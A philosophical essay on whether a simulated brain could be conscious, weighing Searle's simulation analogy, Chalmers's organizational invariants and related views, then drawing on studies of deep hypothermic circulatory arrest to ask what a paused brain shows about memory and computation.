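*Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) illustrates this difficulty with a computer simulation of a visual system made of five neurons. A green light made all five fire, and a red light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the voltages under green light and then added a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording at every moment and injects current to correct any difference. Under red light, the clamp supplied the missing current, and all five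 neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the clamp had nothing to correct, so it injected no current and the neurons drove one another exactly as before.

The clamp had nevertheless removed the system's normal response to red. If an experience requires a computation, and the computation requires the right responses to inputs that do not occur, then switching on a device that does nothing could change or end the experience. Similarly, suppose a guard at a power plant has orders to reopen the valve whenever the safety system closes it. On a day when the pressure stays normal, he does nothing, yet the plant has no working safety system. That is not puzzling, because a safety system is there for emergencies, but it is much stranger to think that a toothache could depend on responses to inputs that never occurred.

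In reply to an older puzzle about idle machinery, Kanai and Ma argue that alternative responses count only if the parts responsible for them are at work in the actual run. The recurrent machine's y register meets this condition because the machine reads and writes it at every step, but unused backup equipment does not. Someone applying this rule might leave the clamp out of the system and conclude that the neurons keep their organization, and the experience with it. Gidon and colleagues consider whether the clamp is external and reply that a red light would immediately show that the organization had changed. The clamp also measures the voltages constantly, so it is not clearly idle. Kanai and Ma's rule gives an answer only after someone has decided which parts belong to the system.

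### Whether a computer's hardware resembles a brain

The parts that act as x and y in a two-register machine are easy to find, but it is much harder to say whether a general-purpose computer running a brain simulation has parts that act as neurons. Beisbart (2014) approaches this question in *Are We Sims?* by asking how computer simulations represent anything.

Beisbart describes simulations as models of several kinds at once. The plant's training program contains equations, so it is a mathematical model. It is also a fictional model, because the equations leave out friction and other details and so describe an imagined, simpler plant. The diagrams on the screen are a pictorial model. The computer is a material model, like a scale model of a car, because it is a physical object that people use to learn about the plant. Only the material model matters much for consciousness. An accurate equation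 or an imagined brain puts nothing brainlike into the machine, and Beisbart thinks a moving picture of a brain contains too little detail to make a monitor conscious.

The material model works through two correspondences. Each state that makes the computer print a line of results corresponds to the state of the simplified model that has the printed values. Because the simplified model leaves out detail, each of its states corresponds to a class of states of the real target. If the simulation is accurate, then when one computer state follows another, the target moves between the corresponding classes in the same order, which is enough to predict what the target will do.

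Beisbart calls this resemblance "extremely thin", because it connects states of the whole computer with states of the whole target and leaves out how the parts interact. In a simulation of many particles, for example, each particle in the target moves because of forces from all the others, but the register that holds its position changes because the computer adds a number from another register. The hardware that stores the program also affects the result, and nothing among the particles corresponds to it. The computer may also store a particle's position in different places at different times. Beisbart accepts for the sake of argument that any matter with the right structure would be conscious, but he denies that an ordinary computer acquires that structure by simulating a brain.

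He also poses a dilemma for people who think simulations can be conscious. The computer states that correspond to conscious brain states may have little in common physically, so it would be odd if they alone produced experience. But if only the hardware's ordinary physical features matter, a computer simulating a brain is much like one simulating a galaxy, and there is no good reason to think that only the brain simulation is conscious.

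A supporter can reply that the states do have something in common. A programmer can change the voltage of one simulated neuron, wherever the computer stores it, and the simulated neurons connected to it will respond as the model requires. Kanai and Ma's test checks for responses of this kind, and they suggest that a real unit of a system might be a combination of hardware elements. But the change still reaches the other simulated neurons through the program, and Kanai and Ma do not claim that such a computer would pass their test. Beisbart restricts his argument to deterministic simulations on all-purpose computers. He sets aside special hardware in which electronic devices connect to one another as neurons do, and accepts that it might be similar enough to a brain.

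### A conditional result

Kanai and Ma's full requirement is that one can translate between the brain and the machine without losing any of the relevant organization. Let s be a state of the brain and a anything that can happen to it, whether an ordinary input or an intervention. In simplified notation, the translation h has to satisfy

h(next_brain(s, a)) = next_machine(h(s), h(a)).

This means that letting the brain change and then translating its state into the machine's gives the same result as translating first and then letting the machine change. The translation has to be one-to-one, and every relevant measurement inside the brain needs a counterpart in the machine. The states must also belong to the systems themselves, rather than being groupings imposed by an observer.

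They prove that if a conscious property depends only on this organization, a machine with the same organization as a brain has the same conscious property. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem does not show that consciousness depends only on organization, or that any existing computer has the organization of a brain.

The power plant example shows why the assumption matters. A very detailed simulation of the plant might meet the same requirement, with every simulated valve and gauge responding correctly to every intervention. It would still deliver no electricity, because the requirement concerns relations among variables, not their physical effects. Ma and Kanai accept that a simulated chloroplast likewise makes no glucose. They add that if consciousness depended on molecular chemistry, a digital brain would lack it for the same reason.

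The mathematics also covers only deterministic systems with a finite number of states that change in separate steps. Brains are noisy and change continuously, and no machine would match one exactly. Kanai and Ma therefore offer an approximate version in which a difference in organization smaller than ε produces a difference in experience smaller than Lε, for some constant L. This assumes that small differences in organization never make a large difference to experience. They do not give a value for L or settle how to measure either difference. They also leave open whether to compare the systems at the scale of molecules, neurons or something larger, although two systems might match at one scale and differ at another.

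Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must name the feature it lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. That is easy with the simulated plant, which has no generator. Bishop and Nasuto accept that a system has its causal organization whether or not anyone interprets it, but deny that sharing this organization is enough. Two systems with the same organization could still differ in their physical constitution, and a description of the organization alone does not show whether a system has anything at stake.

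## What a simulation can and cannot reproduce

Someone who denies that a simulated brain has a mind may have no idea which missing feature is to blame. The power plant seems to make that unnecessary, because if simulations in general lack what their targets produce, a simulated brain will lack a mind. Morris, in *Rain and the brain*, complains that people often bring out the version about simulated storms as if it ended the discussion. As an argument it has two premises and a conclusion:

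1. A simulated power plant produces no electricity, however accurate it is.
2. A simulated brain stands to a mind as a simulated power plant stands to electricity.
3. Therefore a simulated brain produces no mind, however accurate it is.

The disputed second premise has two readings. It may mean only that brains produce minds, as power plants produce electricity. Most people on both sides accept that, but the conclusion does not follow from it, since a simulated calculator produces sums just as a real one does. Alternatively, the premise may mean that a simulation leaves out the mind, as it leaves out electricity. The conclusion then follows, but only because the premise already assumes it.

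To avoid both problems, a defender of the argument has to explain why a simulated power plant produces no electric current. The program reproduces the relations among the plant's pressures, speeds and flows, but it leaves out the magnets and the moving charges that make up a current. The defender then has to claim that a mind also depends on something physical that a simulation leaves out. The argument depends on this claim, and facts about power plants do little to support it.

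In a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Dennett remarked that Searle sometimes seemed to think of intentionality as a "marvelous fluid" that the brain secretes. Searle answered that neurons cause mental states, which are higher-level features of the brain, just as the behavior of water molecules causes liquidity, a higher-level feature of water. The analogy with simulated machines still applies on this view, because a program that simulates water molecules is not liquid, even though liquidity is not a product that leaves the water as current leaves a power plant.

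### Organizational invariants

The standard reply to the argument is that simulations do reproduce some properties, and that having a mind may be one of them. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives a test for which properties these are. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that leaves a system's causal organization intact. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, swapping a small part for another that does the same local job, and changing the links between parts, as when engineers replace a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

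A system can lose most of its properties even when its causal organization is preserved. An airplane on the ground can keep the causal organization it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that affect one another in the same pattern, it eventually stops breaking down food. If peanut butter replaces the paste in a tube of toothpaste, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste.

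Reproducing a power plant's causal organization need not reproduce its electricity either. Suppose an engineer replaces the generator with a dial that moves to 500 whenever the generator would have delivered 500 megawatts, and the grid with a second dial that responds to the first. If the engineer replaces the rest of the plant similarly, every dependency among its parts can remain even though no current flows. The same is true of heat, because a cold machine can have the causal organization of a furnace.

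A power plant implements some computation, as any physical system does, but that is not what makes it a power plant. Chalmers makes this point about digestion, saying that his workstation could implement the same computation as a digestive system without digesting anything. By contrast, he thinks a system has a mind because of the computation it implements.

To connect invariants with computation, he describes a system's organization as a combinatorial-state automaton. The safety system in the power plant has a single state at any time, "running" or "tripped". A combinatorial-state automaton has a list of states, one for each part, and a rule that gives each part's next state. For a system with n parts, in simplified notation, the rule for part i is

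s_i′ = f_i(s_1, s_2, …, s_n, inputs).

Kanai and Ma's machine with the variables x and y is a small example. Chalmers argues that a large enough list could capture the causal organization of a brain. The list would have to round off continuous quantities, but he thinks it implausible that thought depends on the tenth decimal place, because noise in the brain would swamp such small differences. Any machine that implements the list shares the brain's causal organization and therefore all of its organizational invariants, including pain if pain is one of them.

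One answer to the objection that a computer model is "just a simulation" is that a program on paper is abstract, but when a computer runs it, circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do. On this view, the running machine replicates the target's invariants, meaning the properties that depend only on its causal organization, and simulates its other properties. A hurricane by definition involves wind and air, so the machine can only simulate one.

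The answer assumes that the machine shares the target's organization. Chalmers says it will if it is designed appropriately. He suggests that each item on the list should correspond to a distinct region of the machine, although he allows for alternatives. Beisbart's doubts about ordinary computers matter here because a program may store one neuron's value in different places at different times. A supporter of computer minds must either show that such a machine still shares the target's organization or rely on special hardware.

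### From calculators to pain

A program that copies a calculator gate by gate shares its organization, and when it gets 4 from 2 + 2, it has really added. Addition is preserved whenever the organization is, which is all an invariant requires. It doesn't even need the same organization, since a program that reaches the sum by quite different steps has also added. In 1999, in another exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle granted that his pocket calculator is better than he is at producing answers, but denied that it has the conscious thoughts that go with doing arithmetic.

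Simulated calculation is clearly real calculation only if calculating means reaching correct answers by a reliable procedure. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), three students argue about whether it means more. Pat, who studies biology, doubts that a cash register calculates by turning its gears, because it understands nothing. Sandy, who studies philosophy, agrees that it does not feel what a schoolchild feels when doing sums, but asks why calculation should require that. If it did, Sandy argues, a program would also have to make careless mistakes and doodle on its paper to genuinely calculate.

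A simulation can reproduce a chess game because the position and the legal moves depend on relations among the pieces. This is also why people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or by mail. If someone simulates a world championship match with one program for each player, the games and any checkmates are real. However, neither program becomes world champion, because the title depends on a federation outside the computer.

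Planning a route also depends partly on the outside world. An engineer can simulate a car's navigation unit on a desktop computer, print the directions and drive home by them. The simulated unit really finds the shortest path through its map, but whether its directions lead home depends on the actual roads. Chalmers accepts that knowledge depends on the outside world in a similar way, so he claims only that organization fixes the brain's contribution to such states. For example, a woman who knows that a bridge is open would no longer know it if the bridge closed, even if nothing in her brain changed.

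Money is harder to classify. *From cacophony to hierarchy* groups it with calculators, on the ground that digitized currency is real currency. An entry of 100 dollars on a bank's own computer is indeed 100 dollars. But if an economist ran an exact copy of the bank's software to study a financial crisis, 100 dollars in the copy would buy nothing. The two computers have the same organization, so organization alone does not make an entry money. People elsewhere must also accept it as payment. Searle (2002) lists the New York stock market with the weather as things a computer can simulate in the same sense as it can simulate a brain, and a crash in the simulated market would ruin no actual investor.

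One could widen the system to include everyone who uses the money and simulate the entire economy. Whether that simulation would contain money depends on whether its simulated people really accept anything as payment, which is a question about minds. The test therefore can't help settle the dispute about minds, because its result depends on how that dispute is settled.

A simulated poet raises a similar problem. A simulated power plant cannot produce real current, but a simulated poet can produce real text, because the same words can exist in ink, sound or computer memory. Fourteen suitable lines may be enough to make that text a sonnet. But if a poem has to express what somebody meant, the text is a poem only if the simulated poet meant something.

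The word "memory" covers several properties, and the test gives different results for them. In one ordinary sense, a machine has memory if it stores what happens to it and uses the record later. This property is an invariant because it concerns only causes and effects. Remembering a childhood also requires having had one. If one machine recorded real events and another left the factory with an invented past, the two could have the same organization, but only the first would remember its past. Recalling the smell of a kitchen may also feel like something, which raises the same difficulty as pain.

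Pain has a causal role, and a sufficiently exact simulation of a brain would have a state with that role, at least in relation to a simulated body. Chalmers accepts that causal roles define what he calls psychological properties, such as learning, belief and perception, but he thinks they are unlikely to define phenomenal properties, which concern how an experience feels.

He therefore needs a separate argument for the feeling of pain. He imagines gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, and argues that if this changed the person's experience, the person could not notice. If the argument works, the feeling is an invariant and the simulated brain is in pain. If it fails, we cannot use the test to tell whether the feeling is more like addition or more like heat, because nobody knows what the feeling consists in.

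### The level on which consciousness depends

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) examines Searle's hurricane argument using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. The levels are what a system computes, the steps it follows to compute it (the algorithm), and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Higher-level descriptions ignore some differences between systems. For example, a silicon calculator and a mechanical one that follow the same steps have the same description at the level of the algorithm.

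The paper defines the critical level for consciousness as the least detailed description that still keeps everything consciousness depends on. A simulation keeps the algorithm of what it simulates but discards the physical makeup. Simulating a hurricane or a tikka masala therefore doesn't produce a real one, but a simulated calculator really does calculate. If the critical level for consciousness is the algorithm, an accurate simulation of a brain is conscious. If the critical level is physical, the simulation discards something consciousness depends on. The paper concludes that Searle's argument "simply assumes an answer" about where the critical level lies. Seth, who uses the rainstorm comparison himself, is one of the fourteen authors, although the paper notes that they do not necessarily share every view in it.

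This criticism is sound when applied to the hurricane example on its own, but it is less fair to Searle's case as a whole, which rests on the Chinese Room. It also applies to his opponents, because anyone who argues that a simulated brain must be a mind because a simulated calculator is a calculator has assumed an answer too.

Consciousness may also depend on more than one level. The paper treats a single critical level as an idealization, and places it at the finest level of description that any part of a theory requires. Suppose pain needs both a certain algorithm and a certain chemistry. The critical level is then chemical, and a simulation would have no pain even though it reproduced the algorithm. The power plant's safety system likewise needs both the right logic and a valve that can stop real steam.

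### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the analogy can answer that Chalmers has conceded most of what they need, since he says that most properties are not organizational invariants. Flight, heat, digestion, electric current, lactation and photosynthesis all depend on more than organization. Someone who knew only that consciousness is a natural phenomenon in a bodily organ should expect it to depend on more than organization too. On this view, supporters of computer minds are proposing an exception and need to justify it.

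In *The causal topography of cognition*, published in a journal issue about Chalmers's paper, Harnad (2012) argues that cognition, like heating, is a dynamical property rather than a computational one. On his view, a computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace or of cognition but cannot implement it. Harnad and Chalmers disagree partly about what "causal structure" covers. In Chalmers's sense, a computer could share a furnace's causal structure and stay cold. Harnad's claim makes sense only if the structure includes the power to heat. Choosing between these definitions still leaves open whether feeling is like heat.

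Few natural phenomena are invariant under simulation, but how much this proves about consciousness depends on what we compare consciousness with, and there is no neutral list of phenomena to use. Other organs produce substances such as bile and sweat, which no program could supply. Nervous systems also recognize faces, remember where food is and keep a lobster's stomach muscles in rhythm, and much of this could be done in a different material. The brain belongs in both groups, because it gives off heat and releases hormones but also works out where a ball will land.

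Counting how many natural phenomena are invariants would give, at most, a starting probability that consciousness is one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one phenomenon in ten is an invariant, so the starting odds for consciousness are 1 to 9. Evidence that is nine times as likely if consciousness is an invariant as if it is not would make the odds even, a probability of 50 percent. A low starting probability therefore does not settle whether consciousness is an invariant.

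Chalmers treats the mind as a special case because air and wind are part of the notion of a hurricane, whereas he sees no equally obvious objection to treating cognition as an invariant. But our notion of a process can leave out things the process depends on. People could identify digestion long before they knew any chemistry, and their everyday notion of it did not include the acids or enzymes it needed. Consciousness could similarly depend on some physical process that our notion of it leaves out. Chalmers does not rely on the notion alone, however, and tries to supply the missing justification with his argument about replacing neurons.

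Anyone who says that a simulated brain would be conscious has to argue that consciousness is an invariant, and anyone who says that it would not be conscious has to argue that consciousness is not an invariant. Kanai and Ma can fairly ask the second person which necessary feature is missing. Someone who says only that nobody has yet shown that computation is enough just needs to find fault with the existing arguments.

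The analogy supports this third, more modest position, because it shows that an accurate simulation need not have all the properties of its target. Searle sometimes claims only this much, as in the 1999 exchange in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that shuffling symbols is not enough "by itself, to guarantee" the brain's power to cause consciousness. But the lack of a guarantee does not establish the argument's conclusion that a simulated brain has no mind.

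Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, also move from the modest claim to the strong one. They correctly call substrate independence a debatable metaphysical hypothesis and not a scientific fact, but they also conclude that an AI system can at best mimic a conscious subject. They base this conclusion on a theory they call biological idealism, according to which experience is fundamental and a living body is its necessary physical sign. They acknowledge that empirical data alone do not decide among such theories, and argue for theirs on grounds of coherence and simplicity. Their theory is a metaphysical hypothesis too, so their burden of proof is at least as heavy as their opponents'.

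### Electricity in a simulated city

Suppose the engineers add a town to the training program. Its simulated streetlights come on when the simulated plant starts up and go out when the plant's shaft cracks. A supporter of computer minds might now deny even the first premise, arguing that the simulated plant does produce electricity for the simulated town's residents.

In a dialogue by Hofstadter, Chris, a physics student, points out that a simulated hurricane does not tear the computer's memory apart with 200-mile-an-hour winds or flood the floor of the machine room. Sandy answers that a detailed enough program could include people on the ground, who would feel the wind and rain just as we do. Sandy says an outside observer would need "computational glasses" to see the storm, meaning they would have to interpret the contents of the memory. There they would find broken links among data and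 drastically altered values, which Sandy calls the flood and the devastation.

Chris objects that with such glasses anything could count as a hurricane. Sandy accepts that we recognize hurricanes only by their effects and the pattern they share, and compares the glasses to a radio operator's skill at recognizing a person behind a stream of Morse code. Pat replies that there is a real person behind the Morse code, perhaps in Fiji, whereas decoding the computer's memory reveals only the shadow of a storm. Sandy then admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, though not as silly as it first seems.

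Sandy says that the simulated people would experience the storm, but this is true only if a simulated person can have experiences, so it cannot help to prove that simulated minds are minds. The reply does show that if simulated people can feel, a dry floor in the machine room is no evidence about what they feel. Searle's letters of 1982 and 1999 do not discuss this reply, but his distinction between simulation and duplication gives him an obvious answer. He could say that simulated people are to people as simulated rain is to rain, so adding them to the program only gives it more things to represent.

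Sandy then argues that thought is a better candidate than a hurricane for being reproduced by a simulation. Several billion physically different brains all think, so Sandy concludes that the abstract pattern must be what matters and that any medium with the same pattern would think. But all those brains contain living neurons, so, as with gas plants of a single design, we cannot tell from these examples whether the shared material matters.

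In his 1982 reply to Searle in the letters of The New York Review of Books, Dennett pointed to the effects a computer can have outside a simulation. A computer with the right sensors and motors can really control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it. Likewise, a suitable program connected to the valves of a real power plant could control the plant, though the computer itself would generate no current.

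Dennett thought that a brain's contribution to a body is control. He argued that an artificial brain with all the same powers of control would be a working brain, and that anyone who had one would have a mind. According to Dennett, Searle granted in conversation that a silicon chip, or even a contraption of beer cans, could in principle have all these powers. Dennett asked what other powers a mind could need, and where their physical effects would show up if they made no difference to behavior.

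Searle replied that two systems could behave alike while only one had mental states, just as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different internal principles. The example answers the charge that his view is absurd, but both machines are real locomotives, because pulling trains is what makes something a locomotive. The analogy can support either view, since Dennett could compare having a mind to pulling the train and Searle could compare it to running on steam.

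The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived the dispute in a 1999 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Searle had said that a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that a well-designed artificial stomach could, and that he was proposing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, not mere simulations. Searle objected that "functionally equivalent" could mean producing the same behavior as a brain or producing the same conscious states. An artificial stomach has to break down food, so it needs acid, enzymes or something else with the same effect, and a program that tracks their concentrations is not enough. Searle allowed that hardware with a different chemistry might also produce consciousness.

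Chalmers has since argued, in his book *Reality+* (2022), that virtual objects are real digital objects, which exist as patterns of bits in a computer. SelfAwarePatterns' *Information, computation, and reality* (2022) reports that he admits every bit we currently know of depends on something physical, such as a transistor with components of its own. On this view, the simulated 500 megawatts is a real pattern in the computer's memory, and it causes changes in the cells that represent the streetlights. That answers Pat, because it makes the simulated electricity more than a shadow. But the engineers still could not boil a kettle with it, so the first premise of the analogy remains true of electricity as they use the word.

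### Wet inside the simulation and felt inside the simulation

On Chalmers's view, it makes sense to call something wet inside a simulation. When the pattern for rain reaches the pattern for a coat, the coat's pattern changes and then affects other patterns according to the program's rules for wet coats. The coat is wet in relation to the rest of the simulated town, although nothing in the computer is damp.

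Within a simulation, a patient can be in pain in the same sense that a coat can be wet. Suppose a hospital trains nurses with a program in which a patient's pain is 8 out of 10 and falls to 3 after a dose of morphine. The number responds to simulated injuries and drugs, and it makes the simulated patient groan. Yet nobody supposes that the program hurts anyone.

If a pain inside a simulation hurts somebody, it is a real pain. It is real without qualification even though the programmer does not feel it, just as a patient's toothache is even though the dentist does not feel it. Simulated rain can be a real pattern that acts as rain for other patterns without being water, but pain has no similar halfway status, because either someone feels it or the computer only represents it. A functionalist who identifies pain with its causal role would agree. They would call a state of a simulated brain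 real pain if it had the complete role, and would say that the hospital's single number has far too little of that role to count.

A programmer can write rules that make a coat wet inside a simulation, but nobody has shown that adding more such rules would turn a represented pain into a felt one. This counts against using the example of the simulated town to defend the claim that computers can have minds.

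The power plant analogy is less appealing when applied to pain. An inspector can find out whether a plant works by measuring the current it delivers to the grid, and the absence of that current shows that a simulated plant generates none. But finding no pain outside a simulated brain is no evidence that it feels nothing, because a living brain delivers no pain to its surroundings either.

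## What a broken machine shows

An inspector who measures no current from a power plant does not yet know why. The plant may have a cracked shaft, or it may exist only in a training simulation. The table compares both cases with a working plant.

| Plant | Material | Organization | Activity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Boiler, turbine, generator | Intact | Steam turns the generator | 500 megawatts |
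| Broken | The same | Interrupted at the shaft | Generator stands still | None |
| Simulated | Computer chips | Modeled in a program | Voltages change the numbers in memory | Waste heat, and "500" on a screen |

The broken power plant has the right materials but produces no electricity, so having the right materials is not enough. A heap of the same steel and copper in a scrapyard would show this too. The simulated plant also produces no electricity, so modeling the plant's organization is not enough either.

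A corpse has a brain of the right material but no mind, so a mind needs something besides the material. It does not follow that a mind is only a matter of organization and could exist without that material. Replacing the broken plant's shaft would restore its organization and its output, but nobody concludes from this that electricity is only organization.

A broken machine can't settle whether minds are substrate independent. A calculator that falls down the stairs stops adding, just as a power plant with a cracked shaft stops generating electricity. The two machines differ only when simulated, because a simulated calculator still adds but a simulated power plant generates no electricity. The dispute about brains is over whether a simulated one would still have a mind.

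### Damage, pauses and sleep

A power plant can also stop because its gas has run out. Its parts are intact, and it will generate again once the gas returns. Computers can likewise be broken, as when a memory chip cracks, or merely stopped, as when a program is paused. When a laptop hibernates, it copies its working memory to disk before turning off, and later resumes at the same point. If the power fails before the copy is made, the files on the disk survive, but anything held only in working memory is lost.

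In death, the brain first stops working and is then damaged. Ziganshin and Elefteriades (2013), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, explain that the brain stores no glucose. When blood flow stops, its cells run short of ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, and acid builds up inside them. Lack of oxygen also makes neurons release glutamate, a chemical messenger that lets calcium into cells by opening channels, and the excess calcium eventually kills them. For the first few minutes, nearly all the brain's material and wiring are still in place, but the person is already unconscious.

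In dreamless sleep, the brain is undamaged and its neurons keep firing, often in a slow rhythm that appears as delta waves on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Deep anesthesia also leaves the cells alive. If people in these states feel nothing, then living, firing neurons are not enough for experience, and the kind of activity matters. A computational functionalist can say that the brain has stopped running the relevant computation, while a biological naturalist, who thinks consciousness depends on causal powers of living brains that computation alone does not supply, can say that some necessary physical process has stopped.

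People in these states might feel something and then forget it, since the main evidence that they feel nothing is that they report nothing afterwards. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which 2 to 12 percent of anesthetized patients showed signs of having learned something they could not consciously recall. This does not prove that the patients were conscious, but it shows that a lack of recall is weak evidence that nothing was happening in their minds.

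### Stopping the blood at 18 degrees

Surgeons sometimes stop a patient's circulation completely to repair the aorta, the body's main artery, near the branches that supply the head. In this procedure, called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they cool the patient first, which slows both of the processes that kill brain cells. At Yale, where Ziganshin and Elefteriades work, the team packs the patient's head in ice and uses a heart-lung machine to cool the patient to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes, then stops the circulation. In 394 patients, the arrest lasted 31 minutes on average and 66 minutes at most. Rewarming takes about an hour.

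As the brain cools, the EEG weakens, breaks into bursts separated by flat stretches, and finally goes flat. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded these changes in 109 patients. The bursts appeared at an average of 24.4 °C and electrical silence at 17.8 °C, but patients varied widely. Only 60 percent were silent by the time they had reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. Silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. At 20 °C, which counts as deep hypothermia, 75 to 88 percent of patients still have some electrical activity, according to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*.

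A patient's brain was therefore not necessarily silent during this operation. Some surgeons check for silence with EEG. Murashita and Pochettino, in *Intraoperative Electroencephalogram-Guided Deep Hypothermia Plus Antegrade and/or Retrograde Cerebral Perfusion*, describe 157 operations, 141 of them with EEG, in which the plan was to keep cooling the patient until the brain waves disappeared.

Even a flat EEG does not mean that everything has stopped. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies and found that researchers often define silence as activity below 2 microvolts for two or three minutes. Scalp electrodes could miss very weak activity or activity deep in the brain. The cells also keep using energy. Ziganshin and Elefteriades put the body's metabolic rate at 12 to 25 percent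 of normal when it is cooled to 18 °C.

Ross and colleagues looked for signs of consciousness during the arrest. They enrolled 36 patients and planned to play the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones every five minutes while blood flow was stopped. None of the 35 patients they later interviewed remembered hearing the words. When asked to name three fruits, three patients gave the right ones, but the researchers acknowledge that these fruits are common and the answers may have been luck.

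The researchers obtained usable EEG recordings from only nine patients, three of whom showed delta waves during the arrest. They take this as a possible sign of some consciousness. Delta waves are typical of sleep, however. The timing is also odd, because a brain should become quieter when it loses its blood supply, yet all three recordings were flat for the five minutes before blood flow stopped and flat again after it returned. With nine recordings from electrodes on the forehead, it is hard to rule out an equipment fault or a timing error.

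When the patient warms up, the activity comes back. Stecker's group followed the rewarming in a companion paper, also titled *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001). The brain's responses to stimulation returned first, then bursts of EEG activity, and then a continuous EEG. Warm blood is enough to restart the activity without anyone feeding the old pattern of firing back into the brain, just as gas is enough to restart an undamaged power plant.

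### What patients keep and what they lose

Ziganshin and Elefteriades describe a 78-year-old woman who, at seven the morning after her operation, spelled the twelve-letter name "Elefteriades" forwards and backwards without hesitation. This is only one patient, and they favor this technique over others that keep some blood flowing to the brain. But larger studies also found that many patients recover well.

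*Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009) reported on people with mentally demanding jobs. Of 45 who received a questionnaire, 29 replied. Their circulatory arrests had lasted 17 to 54 minutes. On a scale where 3 means "not much change" since before the operation, they rated themselves 3.01 on average, and 21 similar patients whose surgery had not involved an arrest rated themselves 3.09. Spouses and other informants gave almost the same scores. However, the study relied on people's impressions, and the 16 who did not reply may have been doing worse.

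Studies that tested patients directly found more problems. Reich, Uysal and colleagues enrolled 149 patients for *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults* (1999). Of these, 76 had an arrest and 73 had routine heart surgery without one. The researchers could test only 77 of the 149 at the later follow-up. Patients whose arrest had lasted 25 minutes or more were more likely to do poorly on memory and fine movement, as were older patients.

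The operation as a whole may account for some of the harm. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, Chau, Friedman and colleagues found deficits in 11 of 29 patients (38%) after an arrest and in 13 of 33 (39%) after aortic surgery without one. Some patients' memory declined, but deficits were not more common after longer arrests.

Short arrests are not clearly harmless either. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, tested 170 patients four weeks after arrests of less than 20 minutes. Of the 59 patients cooled below 20 °C, 22 had a deficit, defined as a fall in score of at least one standard deviation in any of five areas. The proportion was similar in patients kept warmer. Ordinary variation in test scores would cause a drop that large in one of the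 five areas for some people, and the study had no comparison group without an arrest. The surgeons also kept some blood flowing to the brain, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of stopping the circulation completely.

More serious injuries also occur. Ziganshin and Elefteriades report strokes in 3.1 percent of their patients, and in 13.1 percent of those whose arrest lasted more than 45 minutes. They attribute most of the strokes to debris from diseased arteries. In the studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, between 0 and 21 percent of patients had neurological problems, ranging from confusion to paralysis.

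These studies mostly scored general abilities, such as attention and memory, and did not test whether patients had kept particular memories from before the operation. The evidence that old memories survive is less formal. Percy's patients included doctors, lawyers and musicians, and a doctor who had lost everything she learned before her operation would be very unlikely to report "not much change". The results rule out a wholesale loss of long-term memory in most patients, but many small losses could have gone undetected.

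### What the pause shows about memory and computation

If long-term memories existed only as a continuing pattern of electrical activity, they would vanish when that activity stopped. They apparently do not, so they must be stored in something that outlasts it. *Structural brain preservation* draws this conclusion and also cites people who recovered with their memories and personalities after severe cold stopped their hearts, for example in avalanches. It adds that worms and slices of rabbit brain have kept signs of long-term memory after freezing.

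The surgical evidence is stronger than the evidence from worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who ran the worm experiment, notes that nobody has independently replicated the experiment and that the worm has only about 300 neurons.

Short-term memory may be different because, according to *Structural brain preservation*, it is more likely to depend on temporary states of brain cells. If it does, the arrest would be less like a laptop hibernating than like one losing power and restarting from its disk. The operation is not a good test of this, because anesthesia interrupts the patient's train of thought before the cooling begins.

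"Structure" here also means more than a wiring diagram. The patient's brain keeps its connections and its living cells, with their membranes, proteins and a reduced supply of energy. Any of these might help to store a memory. Recovery after an arrest shows that together they can preserve memories without continuous firing, but it doesn't show that the connections alone could.

Seeing a mind return when a brain starts working again should not change the odds between the view that the right computation is enough for a mind and the view that a mind also needs the physical powers of living tissue. Recovery is about equally likely on either view, because restarting the same tissue restores both the brain's computation and its physical powers. To tell which of them matters, one would have to restore one without the other.

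A functionalist expects a silent brain to have no experiences, because a paused program computes nothing. Anyone who compares the mind to electric current expects the same. So if the patient has no experiences during the silence, that also does not support the computational side.

### Repairing a brain and simulating it

Some people hope to preserve a brain after death until technology can bring the person back. One method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. According to *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories, this preserves the connections between neurons and probably most of the molecules in place. But it stops all activity and lets the differences in electric charge and chemical concentration across the cells' membranes run down. Warming the brain would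 not restart it, so it is more like the plant with the cracked shaft than the plant without gas.

Future engineers might repair the preserved brain until it works again, or they might scan it and simulate it on a computer, as in uploading after death. These two proposals have different requirements, but both need the preserved tissue to still contain whatever made the person who they were. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* calls the question of whether it does unresolved.

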